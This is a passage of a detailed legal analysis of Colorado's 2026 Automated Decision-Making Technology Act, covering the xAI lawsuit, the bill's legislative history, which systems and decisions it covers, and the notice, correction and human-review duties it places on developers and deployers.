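xAI asked for a declaration, an injunction and its legal costs, but no damages. Once the repeal takes effect, the court will have no future enforcement of the old provisions to prevent, and claims that depend on them will probably be moot. Some of the arguments could be redirected at the 2026 Act:

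| Claim | Target under the 2026 Act |
|---|---|
| Speech: design of Grok | None, because the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination is gone |
| Speech: disclosures | The narrower documentation that developers owe deployers |
| Reach outside Colorado | Any application to decisions made in other states |
| Burden on interstate trade | The remaining duties, which are lighter |
| Vagueness | New terms, such as "materially influence" |
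| Equal protection | None, because the old definition and its diversity exemption are gone |

The notices and explanations that people receive after a decision are also compelled speech in a broad sense. But the duties to provide them fall mainly on deployers, and xAI has said it is not a deployer. To challenge those duties, xAI would have to amend its complaint and show that they apply to it. Even to challenge the developer rules, it would have to show that the new law covers Grok.

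xAI has neither amended nor dropped the suit. The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, last updated on November 16, 2026, shows no answer from Colorado and no request for an injunction. The latest entries concern a lawyer's withdrawal on October 2.

The 28-day period begins only when the rules are final, and they were still in draft when the attorney general's office held a hearing on October 26. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups at the hearing objected to the short time for compliance. Crenshaw (2026) complained in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Weiser had offered only a non-binding statement that he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations."

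For now, the April order gives businesses firmer protection than that statement. The case does not prevent the 2026 Act from taking effect on January 1, and companies will have to comply from that day. But the attorney general may not investigate or sue over violations of the Act while the order stands. If he adopted final rules on December 15, for example, xAI would have until January 12 to seek an injunction, and the order sets no deadline for a ruling.

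Weiser leaves office in January 2027, but the order should also bind his successor because xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity. The order does not specify what happens if xAI never files its request, but dismissal of the case would ordinarily end the protection for everyone.

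## How did the legislature pass the replacement in May 2026?

Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, 2026, four days after the court order in the xAI case, and both chambers had given it final approval by May 12. A group appointed by Governor Polis had negotiated most of the text over the winter and published it as a draft on March 17, before the lawsuit began.

### The governor's work group

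Polis created the Colorado AI Policy Work Group in a letter of October 13, 2025. An earlier group of 26 people had spent the second half of 2024 on the same problem, and its final report listed more disagreements than agreements. That group had included lobbyists and four lawmakers, but Polis left both out of the new one, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group* (2025). The new group had 19 voting members and two nonvoting members, and only five people returned from the first group. A professional facilitator, Berrick Abramson of Confluence Strategies, ran the talks.

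The members came from companies that develop AI, organizations that use it, and labor and advocacy groups. They included Colorado Chamber of Commerce president Loren Furman, Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado, Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project, Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, school technology director Roger Gose and venture investor Adam Burrows. The Colorado Technology Association also had a seat. According to a Denver Post report excerpted in the Chamber's *In the News* (2025), the Chamber had proposed a similar format, with a mediator, in August.

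In his letter, Polis asked for evidence-based policies in line with national standards and wrote that "Colorado should not go it alone." Furman called the schedule "aggressive" and said she would support another delay of the 2024 Act if the talks failed.

The group met behind closed doors and worked through 11 drafts, members said in Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026). Burrows and Sam Gilman, also of the Community Economic Defense Project, acted as go-betweens for the business and consumer sides. In The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026), Burrows said liability and enforcement took hundreds of hours. Members also argued until late in the process over whether to exempt hospitals and insurers entirely. The night before the draft came out, Furman was still suggesting another postponement.

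### The March draft

The draft settled the dispute over liability that had defeated the August 2025 bills. It divided fault between developers and deployers according to what each had done, instead of making them jointly liable. If a landlord used tenant-screening software to choose a building manager, the company that sold the software would not be responsible for the result.

Businesses also got rid of the 2024 Act's risk assessments and its duty to report discrimination. Only the attorney general could enforce the new rules, and a company would have 90 days to correct an alleged violation without paying a penalty. In return, consumer groups won notice before a covered tool is used, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision, and a chance to correct wrong data.

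People could also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable." Some companies and schools had warned that unlimited appeals under the 2024 Act would tie up most of their staff, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). The draft let schools use procedures they already had under FERPA, the federal student privacy law. Gose said small and medium-sized districts lacked the staff to comply with the 2024 Act.

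Polis announced a unanimous agreement, but Coltrain and Klamann reported in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that nearly every member had also voted for "targeted revisions," and that they did not necessarily want the same ones. Burrows was one of the few who voted for the draft as it stood. The vote showed that both sides preferred the draft to the 2024 Act, but not that they had stopped negotiating.

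The members had no agreed plan for getting the draft through the legislature, a process that Robinson described as "clear as mud." Much depended on Rodriguez, who had not taken part in the talks. Coltrain and Klamann recalled that he had once killed his own bill rather than accept changes he disliked. He first responded favorably, saying in Axios' *Colorado nears deal to amend AI law* (2026) that the group had kept important provisions on transparency and discrimination, though he wanted some adjustments.

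Rodriguez made the main change to the draft before introducing the bill. He cut the time companies have to correct a violation from 90 days to 60 and ended the right to correct violations in 2030. *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026), a Colorado Newsline report in Westword, describes the bill as otherwise nearly identical to the draft. Rodriguez called the longer cure period a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and argued that companies should know how to give a disclosure by 2030.

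### The May 5 hearing

The Senate Business, Labor, and Technology Committee heard 23 witnesses on May 5. According to the Colorado General Assembly record, 12 supported the bill, 10 wanted amendments, one was neutral and none testified against it.

| Position | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Support | ACLU of Colorado; Colorado Technology Association; Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition; Community Economic Defense Project; Colorado Consumer Health Initiative; Colorado Education Association; Colorado Association of School Executives; Colorado Hospital Association; American College of Emergency Physicians, Colorado chapter |
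| Amend | Colorado Chamber of Commerce; Consumer Reports; CWA Local 7799; Boulder Area Labor Council; Data & Society; Towards Justice; The Women's Foundation of Colorado; Consumer Data Industry Association; American Innovators Network |
| Neutral | Confluence Strategies (Abramson, the work group's facilitator) |

The witnesses did not split into business and consumer sides. Robinson, Molina, Fox and Gose, who had all helped write the draft, supported the bill. Fox warned lawmakers that changes from outside the work group could upset the compromise. Many of the witnesses who wanted amendments sought opposite changes, with some asking for stronger protection for individuals and others for lighter enforcement against developers. Labor was also divided. The Colorado Education Association, a teachers' union, supported the bill, while the communications workers' local and the Boulder labor council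 asked for changes.

Axios reported that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce supported the bill, but the committee record lists Furman as testifying to amend it. The Chamber's *In the News* (2026) reproduces a Colorado Politics story that also gives the Chamber's position as "amend." Both descriptions have some basis, since Furman told the committee that the work group had "found a balance" between business and consumer interests.

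Rodriguez was less enthusiastic about his own bill, telling the committee that he was "not happy with the end-all product" but that it was a start. He blamed the retreat from the 2024 Act on the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent and on the Trump administration's different approach to AI regulation. He complained that the new bill contained "no testing, no requirements" and that under it people would merely be told that an automated decision had been made. His claim about testing and requirements was close to the truth, but he left out the rights to correct data and to ask for human review. The committee approved the bill 5–0.

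### The votes

The official history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 1 | Rodriguez introduces the bill in the Senate | |
| May 5 | Senate Business, Labor, and Technology Committee | 5–0 |
| May 6 | Senate Appropriations Committee; full Senate amends the bill | 7–0 in committee |
| May 7 | Senate passes the bill; House introduces it | 34–1 |
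| May 8 | House Judiciary Committee amends the bill | 11–0 |
| May 8 | House Appropriations Committee | 10–1 |
| May 9 | House passes the bill, with two members not voting | 57–6 |
| May 12 | Senate accepts the House changes and passes the bill again | 34–1 |
| May 14 | Governor signs | |

Going by the names in FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), all 43 House Democrats and 14 of the 22 House Republicans voted yes, so all six no votes came from Republicans. Most House Republicans had opposed the 2024 Act. The Senate had 23 Democrats and 12 Republicans, and only one senator voted no, so at least 22 Democrats and 11 Republicans must have supported the bill. Republican Senator Mark Baisley cosponsored it from the start, and Senate Minority Leader Cleave Simpson later became a cosponsor.

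These margins overstate how much lawmakers liked the bill. The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* quoted a supporter who voted yes because "some regulation is better than none," and reported that several others had reservations about weakening the 2024 Act. Members could prefer this bill to the old text whether they wanted a stronger law or a lighter one.

### What the amendments changed

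Lawmakers adopted six amendments, five in the Senate and one in the House. The amendments did not change the sections on notices, data correction and human review, or the 60-day cure period. Groups that had asked the committee for stronger individual rights did not get them.

The most important amendment set the law's start date. The Colorado General Assembly's introduced text had no general effective date and contained a safety clause, which allows a Colorado law to take effect as soon as the governor signs it. Only the developers' duty to supply documentation had its own start date, January 1, 2027. The landlord would have owed applicants notices and explanations from mid-May, months before her screening company had to give her the information she needed to write them. Law and the Workplace's *Colorado takes a major step towards rewriting its AI law* (2026) reports that the work group had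 proposed January 1, 2027 for the whole law, so the omission was probably an oversight.

The Senate's amended text of May 6 restored that date but let some provisions take effect immediately, including the instructions for the attorney general to write rules on explanations and consumer rights. The same change postponed the repeal of the 2024 Act until January. The repeal would otherwise have been immediate.

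The list of provisions that begin early appears to contain a mistake. It includes subsection 6-1-1706(6), which concerns adding parties to a lawsuit, but omits subsection (5), which gives the attorney general the general power to write rules, including rules on what "materially influence" means. The Colorado General Assembly's signed text has the same numbering, so that power formally begins only on January 1, 2027.

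Senators also replaced "other law" with "existing law" throughout the liability section. As introduced, the bill said that it did not create joint and several liability except as "other law" permitted, which could include statutes passed later. "Existing law" more naturally means the law already in force. Companies can now argue that the Act does not allow new kinds of liability. The practical effect may be small, because a future legislature can still change the liability rules directly.

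The Senate also reworded the exemption for insurers that already follow Colorado's law on algorithms in insurance. The introduced version could be read to exempt an insurer only if its affiliated companies were also subject to that law. The new wording makes this reading harder to defend.

The House fixed two problems that the Senate had created. The Colorado General Assembly's May 6 text applied the law to decisions made after "the effective date of this act," although different parts now had different effective dates. It also delayed the attorney general's $46,190 appropriation until January 2027, even though he was supposed to finish the rules by then. The signed law sets January 1, 2027 as the date for decisions and makes the money available without that delay. These corrections probably came from the House Judiciary Committee's May 8 amendment, the only one the House adopted. The amendment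 required the Senate to vote again on May 12, one day before the session ended.

### The signing

Polis signed the bill on May 14, the day after adjournment, although he had 30 days to act on it. It was the first bill he signed after the session, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). That day he also signed a bill requiring state agencies to review their rules every five years, and said he wanted "the minimum amount of regulation to achieve the best outcome."

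Senate President James Coleman, who sponsored the bill with Rodriguez, said he had applied for a job under the name Rashad and heard nothing. Two weeks later, he said, he applied for the same job under the name James and got it. He said that neither people nor technology should discriminate like that. The 2026 Act would entitle an applicant like him to an explanation if a covered tool had influenced the rejection, but the applicant would have to rely on older anti-discrimination laws to challenge the rejection.

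### Why the bill moved so quickly

The bill moved quickly after May 1 because the session ended on May 13. A similar deadline had not been enough in 2025, when Rodriguez introduced his bill at almost the same point in the session and it failed. The main difference in 2026 was that business and consumer representatives had already spent months bargaining over the text. They could defend it together, and lawmakers who reopened one part risked losing the rest.

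The June 30 deadline gave lawmakers a stronger reason to act than they had in 2025. Their next regular session was not until January 2027, so without a new law or a special session, the 2024 Act would have taken effect as written. The work group's draft gave them an alternative to another postponement.

The lawsuit probably mattered less. xAI sued more than three weeks after the work group published its draft, so the suit could not have caused the main compromises. The April 27 order relieved some of the pressure on businesses, but it also weakened Rodriguez's position, because blocking the bill would only have preserved a law that the attorney general could not yet enforce.

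## Which systems and decisions does the new law cover?

The 2026 Act puts duties on a business only if its software is automated decision-making technology (ADMT), someone uses it in a consequential decision in one of seven covered domains, and its output materially influences that decision. Such software is *covered ADMT*. Section 6-1-1701 of the signed text published by the Colorado General Assembly contains the definitions and most of the exclusions. Other sections set special terms for insurers, health-care bodies, lenders and schools.

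The Act applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A landlord with one vacant apartment must therefore ask the same questions as a national property company.

### Automated decision-making technology

Software is automated decision-making technology (ADMT) if it processes personal data and computes a prediction, recommendation, classification, ranking, score or "other information" that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. As in Colorado's privacy law, personal data means information that could reasonably be linked to an identifiable person, except de-identified or publicly available information.

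The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, note that a system would qualify even if it only checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range. Crenshaw asked the attorney general to declare that tools applying fixed "if-then" cutoffs are not covered, since they exercise no discretion of their own. The Act gives this argument little support. A program that rejects every applicant who earns less than three times the rent is classifying people, and the definition does not require the program to have any discretion.

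NetChoice, a technology trade association, warned that a literal reading of the definition could cover calendar software, search functions and fitness wearables, but it quoted only the first half. A fitness tracker counts as ADMT only when someone uses its readings in a decision about a person, and even then the other two conditions must be met.

The Act lists 14 kinds of software that are not ADMT, including antivirus programs, firewalls, databases, calculators, spell-checkers and web hosting. It excludes spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and run without machine learning or large AI models. A landlord who types applicants' incomes into a spreadsheet and compares them herself is outside the law, but she would lose the exclusion if she let an AI feature rank them. The Act is less clear about an ordinary formula that sorts the applicants and marks the lowest incomes in red, because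 the spreadsheet may then no longer "require" human analysis.

Another exclusion covers a tool that an individual uses "solely" for tasks such as summarizing, translating, drafting or routing information "for human review of administrative processing." The last phrase looks like a typo for "human review *or* administrative processing." As printed, it could limit the exclusion to reviews of administrative work. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) describes the exclusion as one for administrative tasks. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) repeats the phrase without explaining it. In June, the department had asked in its *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology (Senate Bill 26-189)* (2026) whether more examples would help to separate ADMT from tools that simply summarize.

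The law separately excludes general chatbots if no person has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the chatbot for use in a consequential decision, and if an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in one. A policy that forbids only automated decisions may not be enough, because a decision that a person makes with a chatbot's help can also be consequential. This could affect xAI, whose consumer terms forbid high-stakes automated decisions.

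### Consequential decisions

A consequential decision is one that "relates to" the provision of something in a covered domain, or to a person's access to it, eligibility for it, selection for it or compensation for it. Approvals count as well as rejections, although a person's rights to an explanation and a review arise only after an adverse outcome. The seven domains have different limits:

| Covered domain | What the Act includes |
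|---|---|
| Education | Enrollment or an education opportunity |
| Employment | Work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship |
| Housing | Leasing or buying residential real estate in Colorado |
| Finance | A "financial or lending service," which the Act does not define |
| Insurance | Underwriting, pricing, coverage, claims and other decisions that materially affect access to benefits |
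| Health care | Health-care services |
| Government | Essential government services and public benefits, including eligibility and renewal |

The Act mainly protects Colorado residents, but it also protects anyone else when a business operating in Colorado evaluates their access to an opportunity there. For example, someone in Kansas who applies for an apartment in Denver has the same protection as a local applicant.

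Several exclusions from this definition add little because they apply only when the third condition, material influence, is not met. The Act excludes "low-stakes or routine" decisions such as scheduling, customer service triage and classroom personalization, but only if they do not materially influence eligibility, selection, pricing or access. Similar limits apply to the exclusions for narrow procedural tasks and routine academic administration. For example, a benefits office's file-sorting software would not be excluded as "administrative routing" if the sorting determined who received benefits.

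Advertising, marketing, search, content moderation and "differentiated product recommendations" are also never consequential decisions, however large their effect. If an advertising system shows the Denver vacancy only to certain users, the people who never see it have no rights under the 2026 Act, though older anti-discrimination laws may help them. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a lender's website steers a borrower toward a more expensive loan. The lender would call that a product recommendation, but the borrower could argue that it is a decision about the terms of credit.

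The Act also excludes activities relating to technology for cybersecurity, fraud prevention, anti-money-laundering controls and compliance with economic sanctions. Facial recognition for sanctions compliance is excluded only if its sole purpose is to confirm someone's identity.

### When a price difference counts

A difference in price, cost sharing, pay or other material terms can be a consequential decision even if the business refuses no one. It counts if it is reasonably likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny a person's access, or otherwise fundamentally alter that access.

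If software sets a landlord's security deposits, an extra $20 would hardly keep anyone out of an apartment, but a demand for two months' rent instead of one could. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) uses that larger deposit as an example of an adverse outcome that a business must explain. The Act does not settle whose finances matter when an extra $1,500 might exclude a cook but make no difference to a surgeon. The phrase "reasonably likely" suggests a general standard, while "the consumer's access" points to the particular applicant.

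The definition of *adverse outcome* adds to the uncertainty. Under one sentence in it, a decision outcome that imposes materially less favorable pricing "materially influences" price. The draft by the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) contained a similar sentence. Its purpose is unclear, because the Act defines the term as the software's output influencing a decision, while here the decision influences a price. A consumer advocate could argue that any materially worse price now counts. The better reading still requires an effect on access, because the legislature wrote that requirement into the definitions of both consequential decisions and adverse outcomes. Insurance may be an exception, since the Act names "pricing" as part of that domain.

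The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* asked the attorney general to clarify that routine risk-based pricing and credit underwriting are not consequential decisions, or to exclude them otherwise. The request has some basis for small differences in interest rates but very little for underwriting, which determines who gets a loan. The Act's special rule for lenders also expressly mentions the denial and pricing of credit.

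### Material influence

An output materially influences a decision if it meets both parts of the definition:

- It is a "non-de minimis" factor used in making the decision, meaning that it is more than trivial.
- It affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying," or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. The wording follows the work group's draft almost exactly.

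The second part can be read in two ways. On a broad reading, software that ranks applicants affects the outcome simply by ranking them. On a narrow reading, ranking is only an example of how software can affect an outcome, and someone must still show that it did. Crenshaw supports the narrow reading, arguing that a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds. Under that reading, the second part also adds more to the definition. But the definition's closing words concern how a decision is made, which favors the broad reading.

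The Act also does not specify how much a human must contribute to a decision. Byte Back (2026), a law firm blog, notes that the definitions of ADMT and material influence do not address the human's role. California's rules, by contrast, cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, called Colorado's threshold significantly lower and asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act when a person keeps full authority over the decision. The Act contains no such presumption, and its phrase "guide, or assist" covers tools that leave the final choice to a person.

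The attorney general may clarify the definition. His October draft would treat an output as trivial if it was not a "substantial factor" in the decision. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, Fisher Phillips says it expects the choice of standard to determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

### Insurers, health care, lenders and schools

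Software can meet all three conditions and still carry few duties, because the Act makes allowances for industries that other laws already regulate.

Insurers receive one of the broadest exemptions. If an insurer is subject to Colorado's earlier law on algorithms and outside consumer data, the 2026 Act treats it and its affiliates as compliant "in the practice of insurance." An insurer that breaks the earlier law may have to answer to the insurance commissioner, but it keeps the exemption because it only has to be subject to that law. An insurer that is not subject to the earlier law must explain adverse outcomes. The exemption does not cover hiring by insurers.

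The exemption for health care is almost as broad. It applies to "covered entities" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and to contractors working for them. Covered entities include health plans and most hospitals and doctors. They must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, but they are exempt from most of the Act except when making employment decisions. A health-care provider qualifies only if it operates from a location in Colorado, so a telehealth company operating from Texas would not qualify even if it treats Coloradans.

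A hospital has further duties if it uses covered ADMT to decide who qualifies for financial assistance, such as discounted care. It must describe the decision and the software's role, list the types of information used, and explain how to request corrections and, where applicable, a human review. It may do this in a general advance disclosure instead of writing to each patient afterward. The exemption is carelessly drafted because it makes the section that defines "covered ADMT" inapplicable, although the hospital's remaining duties depend on that term. A court would probably apply the definition anyway.

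Medical devices overseen by the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are also exempt from most of the Act, as is research and development by drug and device makers the FDA oversees. The device exemption applies to the product, whether or not its user is a HIPAA covered entity.

The law covers lenders but spares them from sending duplicate notices. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and sometimes the Fair Credit Reporting Act, already requires a lender to send a notice when it turns someone down. Colorado accepts that notice if it also meets the state's requirements. An ordinary federal notice gives reasons for the refusal but need not mention software, so the lender will usually have to add a statement about the automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and the applicant's rights. The lender must also give the separate notice that Colorado requires before the software is used, and must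 still offer correction and human review. A landlord who is not a creditor cannot rely on this provision, even if federal law requires her to send a notice after rejecting someone over a screening report.

As in the March draft, schools subject to the student privacy law FERPA can use their existing notice, records and appeal procedures for decisions about education. They must still offer a reasonable way to request correction and, where applicable, reconsideration. This works well for enrolled students but poorly for rejected applicants, because FERPA gives no rights to people who have never attended the school. The Act requires schools to offer this option to "a parent, guardian, or eligible student," which may leave out an adult rejected by a university.

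### Four cases

The tenant-screening score is the clearest case. The software processes credit files, choosing a tenant is a housing decision, and the score both ranks the applicants and limits the landlord to ten files. The man with the mistaken eviction record has suffered an adverse outcome that covered ADMT materially influenced. It is less clear whether the score materially influenced the outcome for the nine applicants she rejected after reading their files. The score helped them reach the last round, and she may have rejected them for her own reasons, but they could argue that it determined whom they competed against. If she had read all sixty files and chosen a tenant before looking at the scores, the software would not have influenced her decision.

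A loan officer might use a language model to reduce each forty-page application to one page. The model processes personal data, and its summaries help the officer make a credit decision. If it only summarizes, the exclusion for summarizing tools probably applies, despite the odd phrase about administrative processing. A second exclusion covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that summarizes information for human review without producing a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. A summary that reports three employers in two years would qualify for this second exclusion. If the summary adds "income appears unstable", it contains an inference, and if the officer relies on that inference, the lender is probably using covered ADMT.

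A plain summary can also change the decision. If the model leaves out the borrower's recent raise, the officer may refuse a loan she would otherwise have approved. The first exclusion has no exception for summaries that influence decisions, so the borrower may have no right to learn that a model wrote the summary.

A landlord might paste ten rental applications into a general chatbot, ask it to rank them and offer the apartment to the top-ranked applicant, even though the chatbot's use policy forbids this. The law's exclusion for such chatbots depends partly on the provider's intentions and policy, but it also fails if "a person" configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision. The better reading of that wording includes the landlord, which makes him a deployer with the usual duties. Otherwise, he could escape the law by breaking the chatbot's rules. The provider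 would owe him no documentation, because a developer has that duty only when it markets, configures, sells or otherwise supplies a tool for such decisions.

In the last case, a bank's software wrongly flags a deposit as suspicious and blocks the customer's checking account for two weeks, so she cannot pay her rent. The decision would appear to meet all three conditions, because the software classified her and determined the outcome, and the August draft rules would include checking accounts in financial services. But the Act excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention," so the bank would probably owe her no explanation under the Act. Marmor and colleagues consider fraud prevention clearly exempt, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) also lists it among the exclusions.

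The exclusion may have limits. Its final words, "required under state or federal law," could apply only to reporting controls or to everything before them. If they apply to everything, the exclusion would not cover fraud monitoring that a bank carries out by choice. Another provision excuses businesses from disclosures that would compromise legally required fraud-prevention programs. That provision would rarely be needed if every decision involving a fraud tool were already outside the law.

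The customer would have a better argument if the bank closed her account permanently instead of blocking it for two weeks, because the bank would then be deciding whether she could have an account at all. The draft rules include "Bank ABC closed your checking account" as a model disclosure but do not indicate whether a fraud flag led to the closure. A lender that used a fraud score to set an interest rate would have an even weaker claim to the exclusion, because it would be using the score to price credit.

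## What must companies tell people, and what can people demand?

The 2026 Act requires the developer of a covered tool to describe it to the deployer. The deployer must tell people that it uses the tool and, after an adverse outcome, what part the tool played. A person with an adverse outcome can ask the deployer to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision.

### What developers tell deployers

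Section 6-1-1702 of the signed text published by the Colorado General Assembly requires a developer to make five things available to each deployer:

- a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of training data, including personal data, as far as the developer knows them
- the tool's known limitations and risks, and the circumstances in which a deployer should not use it
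- instructions for using and monitoring the tool, and for human review where that applies
- any other information the deployer reasonably needs to write its own notices

The company that sells the tenant-screening score might write that it built the tool for residential leasing and trained it on credit files, payment histories and eviction filings. If it knew that the tool sometimes confuses people with the same name, it would have to disclose that too. The landlord could then check an eviction filing before relying on it.

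A developer must disclose only the limitations it knows about. A company that has never measured how often its software mismatches court records has no error rate to report, and the Act does not require it to measure one. A careful developer may therefore have to disclose more flaws than a careless competitor. Large customers, however, can demand test results in their contracts.

Developers must also tell deployers about material updates, substantial modifications and changes to a tool's intended use, limitations or risk controls. An update is material if the developer knows, or reasonably should know, that it is likely to affect the tool's results in a way that matters for its intended use. Doubling the weight of an old eviction would probably qualify. The developer can put the details in public release notes if it notifies each deployer directly. It only has to give notice "within a reasonable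 time," so the landlord might score a round of applicants with the new formula before she hears about the change.

Information can also get lost when several companies build a tool. A company that makes a component for a covered tool, such as a module that matches names to court records, is itself a developer. The Act requires developers to inform deployers but does not expressly require them to inform each other. The module's maker might therefore know about mismatches and never tell the screening company. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules, which it revised in October, would require companies in the middle of the chain to obtain such documents and pass them on.

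A property company that builds a scoring tool only for its own apartments is a deployer, not a developer, and owes applicants the same notices as any other landlord that uses such a tool. If it also licenses the tool to other landlords, it has the duties of both a developer and a deployer. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026) advises companies to identify their role for each use of a tool.

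### Notice before the decision

Before using a covered tool in a consequential decision, a deployer must give clear and conspicuous notice of this, with instructions for getting more information. The deployer can post a prominent public notice instead of writing to each person, if people can reasonably find it where they deal with the deployer, for instance through a link beside the button that submits a rental application. A sentence deep in a privacy policy would probably not be prominent enough.

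The notice can be very short. The landlord does not have to name the software at this stage, list the data it uses or explain how much the score counts. Applicants learn that software will play a part, but not whether its information about them is correct. They gain the right to correct data under the Act only after an adverse outcome, so they cannot use it to fix a mistake before the landlord chooses a tenant.

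The Act also does not let an applicant refuse the software, though the Colorado Privacy Act, the state's general data protection law, sometimes does. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), people can opt out of profiling used in decisions about housing, lending, insurance and other services. A company may deny the request if a human was sufficiently involved in the decision and the company provides certain information about it. The 2026 Act does not explain how its rules fit with this right.

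The privacy law generally applies to businesses that handle data on at least 100,000 Coloradans a year, or 25,000 if they sell data. A large property company might therefore have to honor an opt-out request, while a landlord with one apartment would not.

### The account within 30 days

If a covered tool materially influences an adverse outcome, the deployer must give the affected person a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it within 30 days after the decision. The deployer must also explain the person's rights to correction and review, and provide a simple way to request more details.

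The landlord could describe the decision and the tool's role by writing, "We did not select you for the apartment. Screening software scored every application from 0 to 100, and we read only the ten with the highest scores." The Act does not expressly require her to explain why an applicant's score was low, so she could send nearly the same letter to all fifty people whose files she never opened. The August draft rules would also require her to give the principal reasons.

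The 30 days run from the decision, even if the applicant hears about it later. The Act does not define when a decision with several stages is made. The landlord arguably rejected fifty people on the day she set their files aside, even if she did not sign a lease until the following week, so counting from the earlier date is safer.

An applicant who asks for more details is entitled to the tool's name, its developer, any version number, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used. The Act sets no deadline for the answer. It also does not specify whether the company must name a source, such as a particular court, or can just write "public records," which matters to someone trying to trace an error.

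All these notices must be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English. For at least three years after the decision, the deployer must keep the records reasonably necessary to show compliance. The Act lists version numbers, change logs and notes on risk-reducing changes as examples, but not the applicant's file. A deployer would be wise to keep the file anyway, because without it the deployer would struggle to show that a reviewer had considered the evidence. Developers must also keep their records for three years, counted from when each record was created.

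### What companies can keep secret

Developers and deployers can both withhold trade secrets. If a developer withholds information that a deployer needs for its notices, it must tell the deployer. A deployer that withholds a trade secret from a person must tell that person, but the Act does not specify whether it must describe what it withheld.

A landlord has to give an applicant further details about the tool and its data only to the extent that the developer supplies them. If the developer doesn't share something, the landlord can argue that she hasn't withheld it and has nothing to report, and the applicant may never learn about it.

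The scoring formula and the weight it gives each item are the most likely trade secrets. The tool's name is hardly secret, because the developer sells the tool under that name. The score is more disputed. Crenshaw objected that the October draft rules would let people obtain their scores on request, saying this could help someone reverse-engineer a model. A single score of 41 reveals little about a formula, although thousands of scores with the data behind them could reveal much more. The Act's trade-secret exception for deployers covers only their notices and does not mention the separate right to request personal data.

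### Correcting wrong data

After an adverse outcome, a person can request the personal data used in the decision and ask the deployer to correct anything "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate." Deployers do not have to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations." For example, a rental applicant whose file includes another man's eviction can have it removed, but he cannot use this right to make the landlord raise his score or change the software's prediction that he will damage the apartment.

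Correcting the data does not reverse the decision. The landlord could delete the eviction from her records and leave the rejection in place unless the applicant also asks her to reconsider.

As worded, the Act requires the deployer to provide "instructions" for requesting and correcting data, "consistent with" the Colorado Privacy Act. For this purpose it sets aside several of the privacy law's exceptions, including the one for job applicants and employees, but not the size thresholds. A small landlord could therefore argue that she has to provide instructions but has no duty to correct the data.

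That argument is weak, because instructions would be useless if no one had to follow up on them. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes the provision as a right to "request and correct inaccurate personal data," and the August draft would expressly require deployers to make corrections.

### Human review

The second right is to "meaningful human review and reconsideration" of the decision. The deployer chooses the reviewer, who must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also meet four conditions:

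- consider the relevant primary evidence available, such as a court record or pay stub
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the tool's output
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the main factors that produced it

Crenshaw wrote that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. His summary leaves out the statute's requirements about evidence and information about the tool, and its ban on defaulting to the tool's output. Without those conditions, a reviewer could approve the same score again.

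The Act does not require an independent reviewer, so a landlord who left an application unread in January can review it herself in March. The August draft would require someone other than the original decision-maker to do the review "whenever feasible," which may not be possible for a landlord who works alone.

She may also struggle to meet the fourth condition. To review the score, she has to understand the main factors behind it, but the Act's list of developer documents does not mention those factors. The screening company must give her instructions for human review, and the attorney general could interpret that duty to include the main factors. The company does not have to show her its source code or model weights.

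A deployer must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable," and the Act does not define that phrase. The landlord would find it hard to refuse one applicant, because she could reread his file and check a court record in less than an hour. A company that rejects 20,000 applicants a year could more plausibly object to rereading every file, but many of those applicants will never ask for a review. The words "to the extent" suggest that a company should offer a simpler review when a full one would cost too much. Under the August draft, the company would have to prove that a review was not commercially reasonable.

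### One applicant's case

Suppose the man with the mistaken eviction applies for the Denver apartment in January 2027, and the landlord follows the law:

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What he learns |
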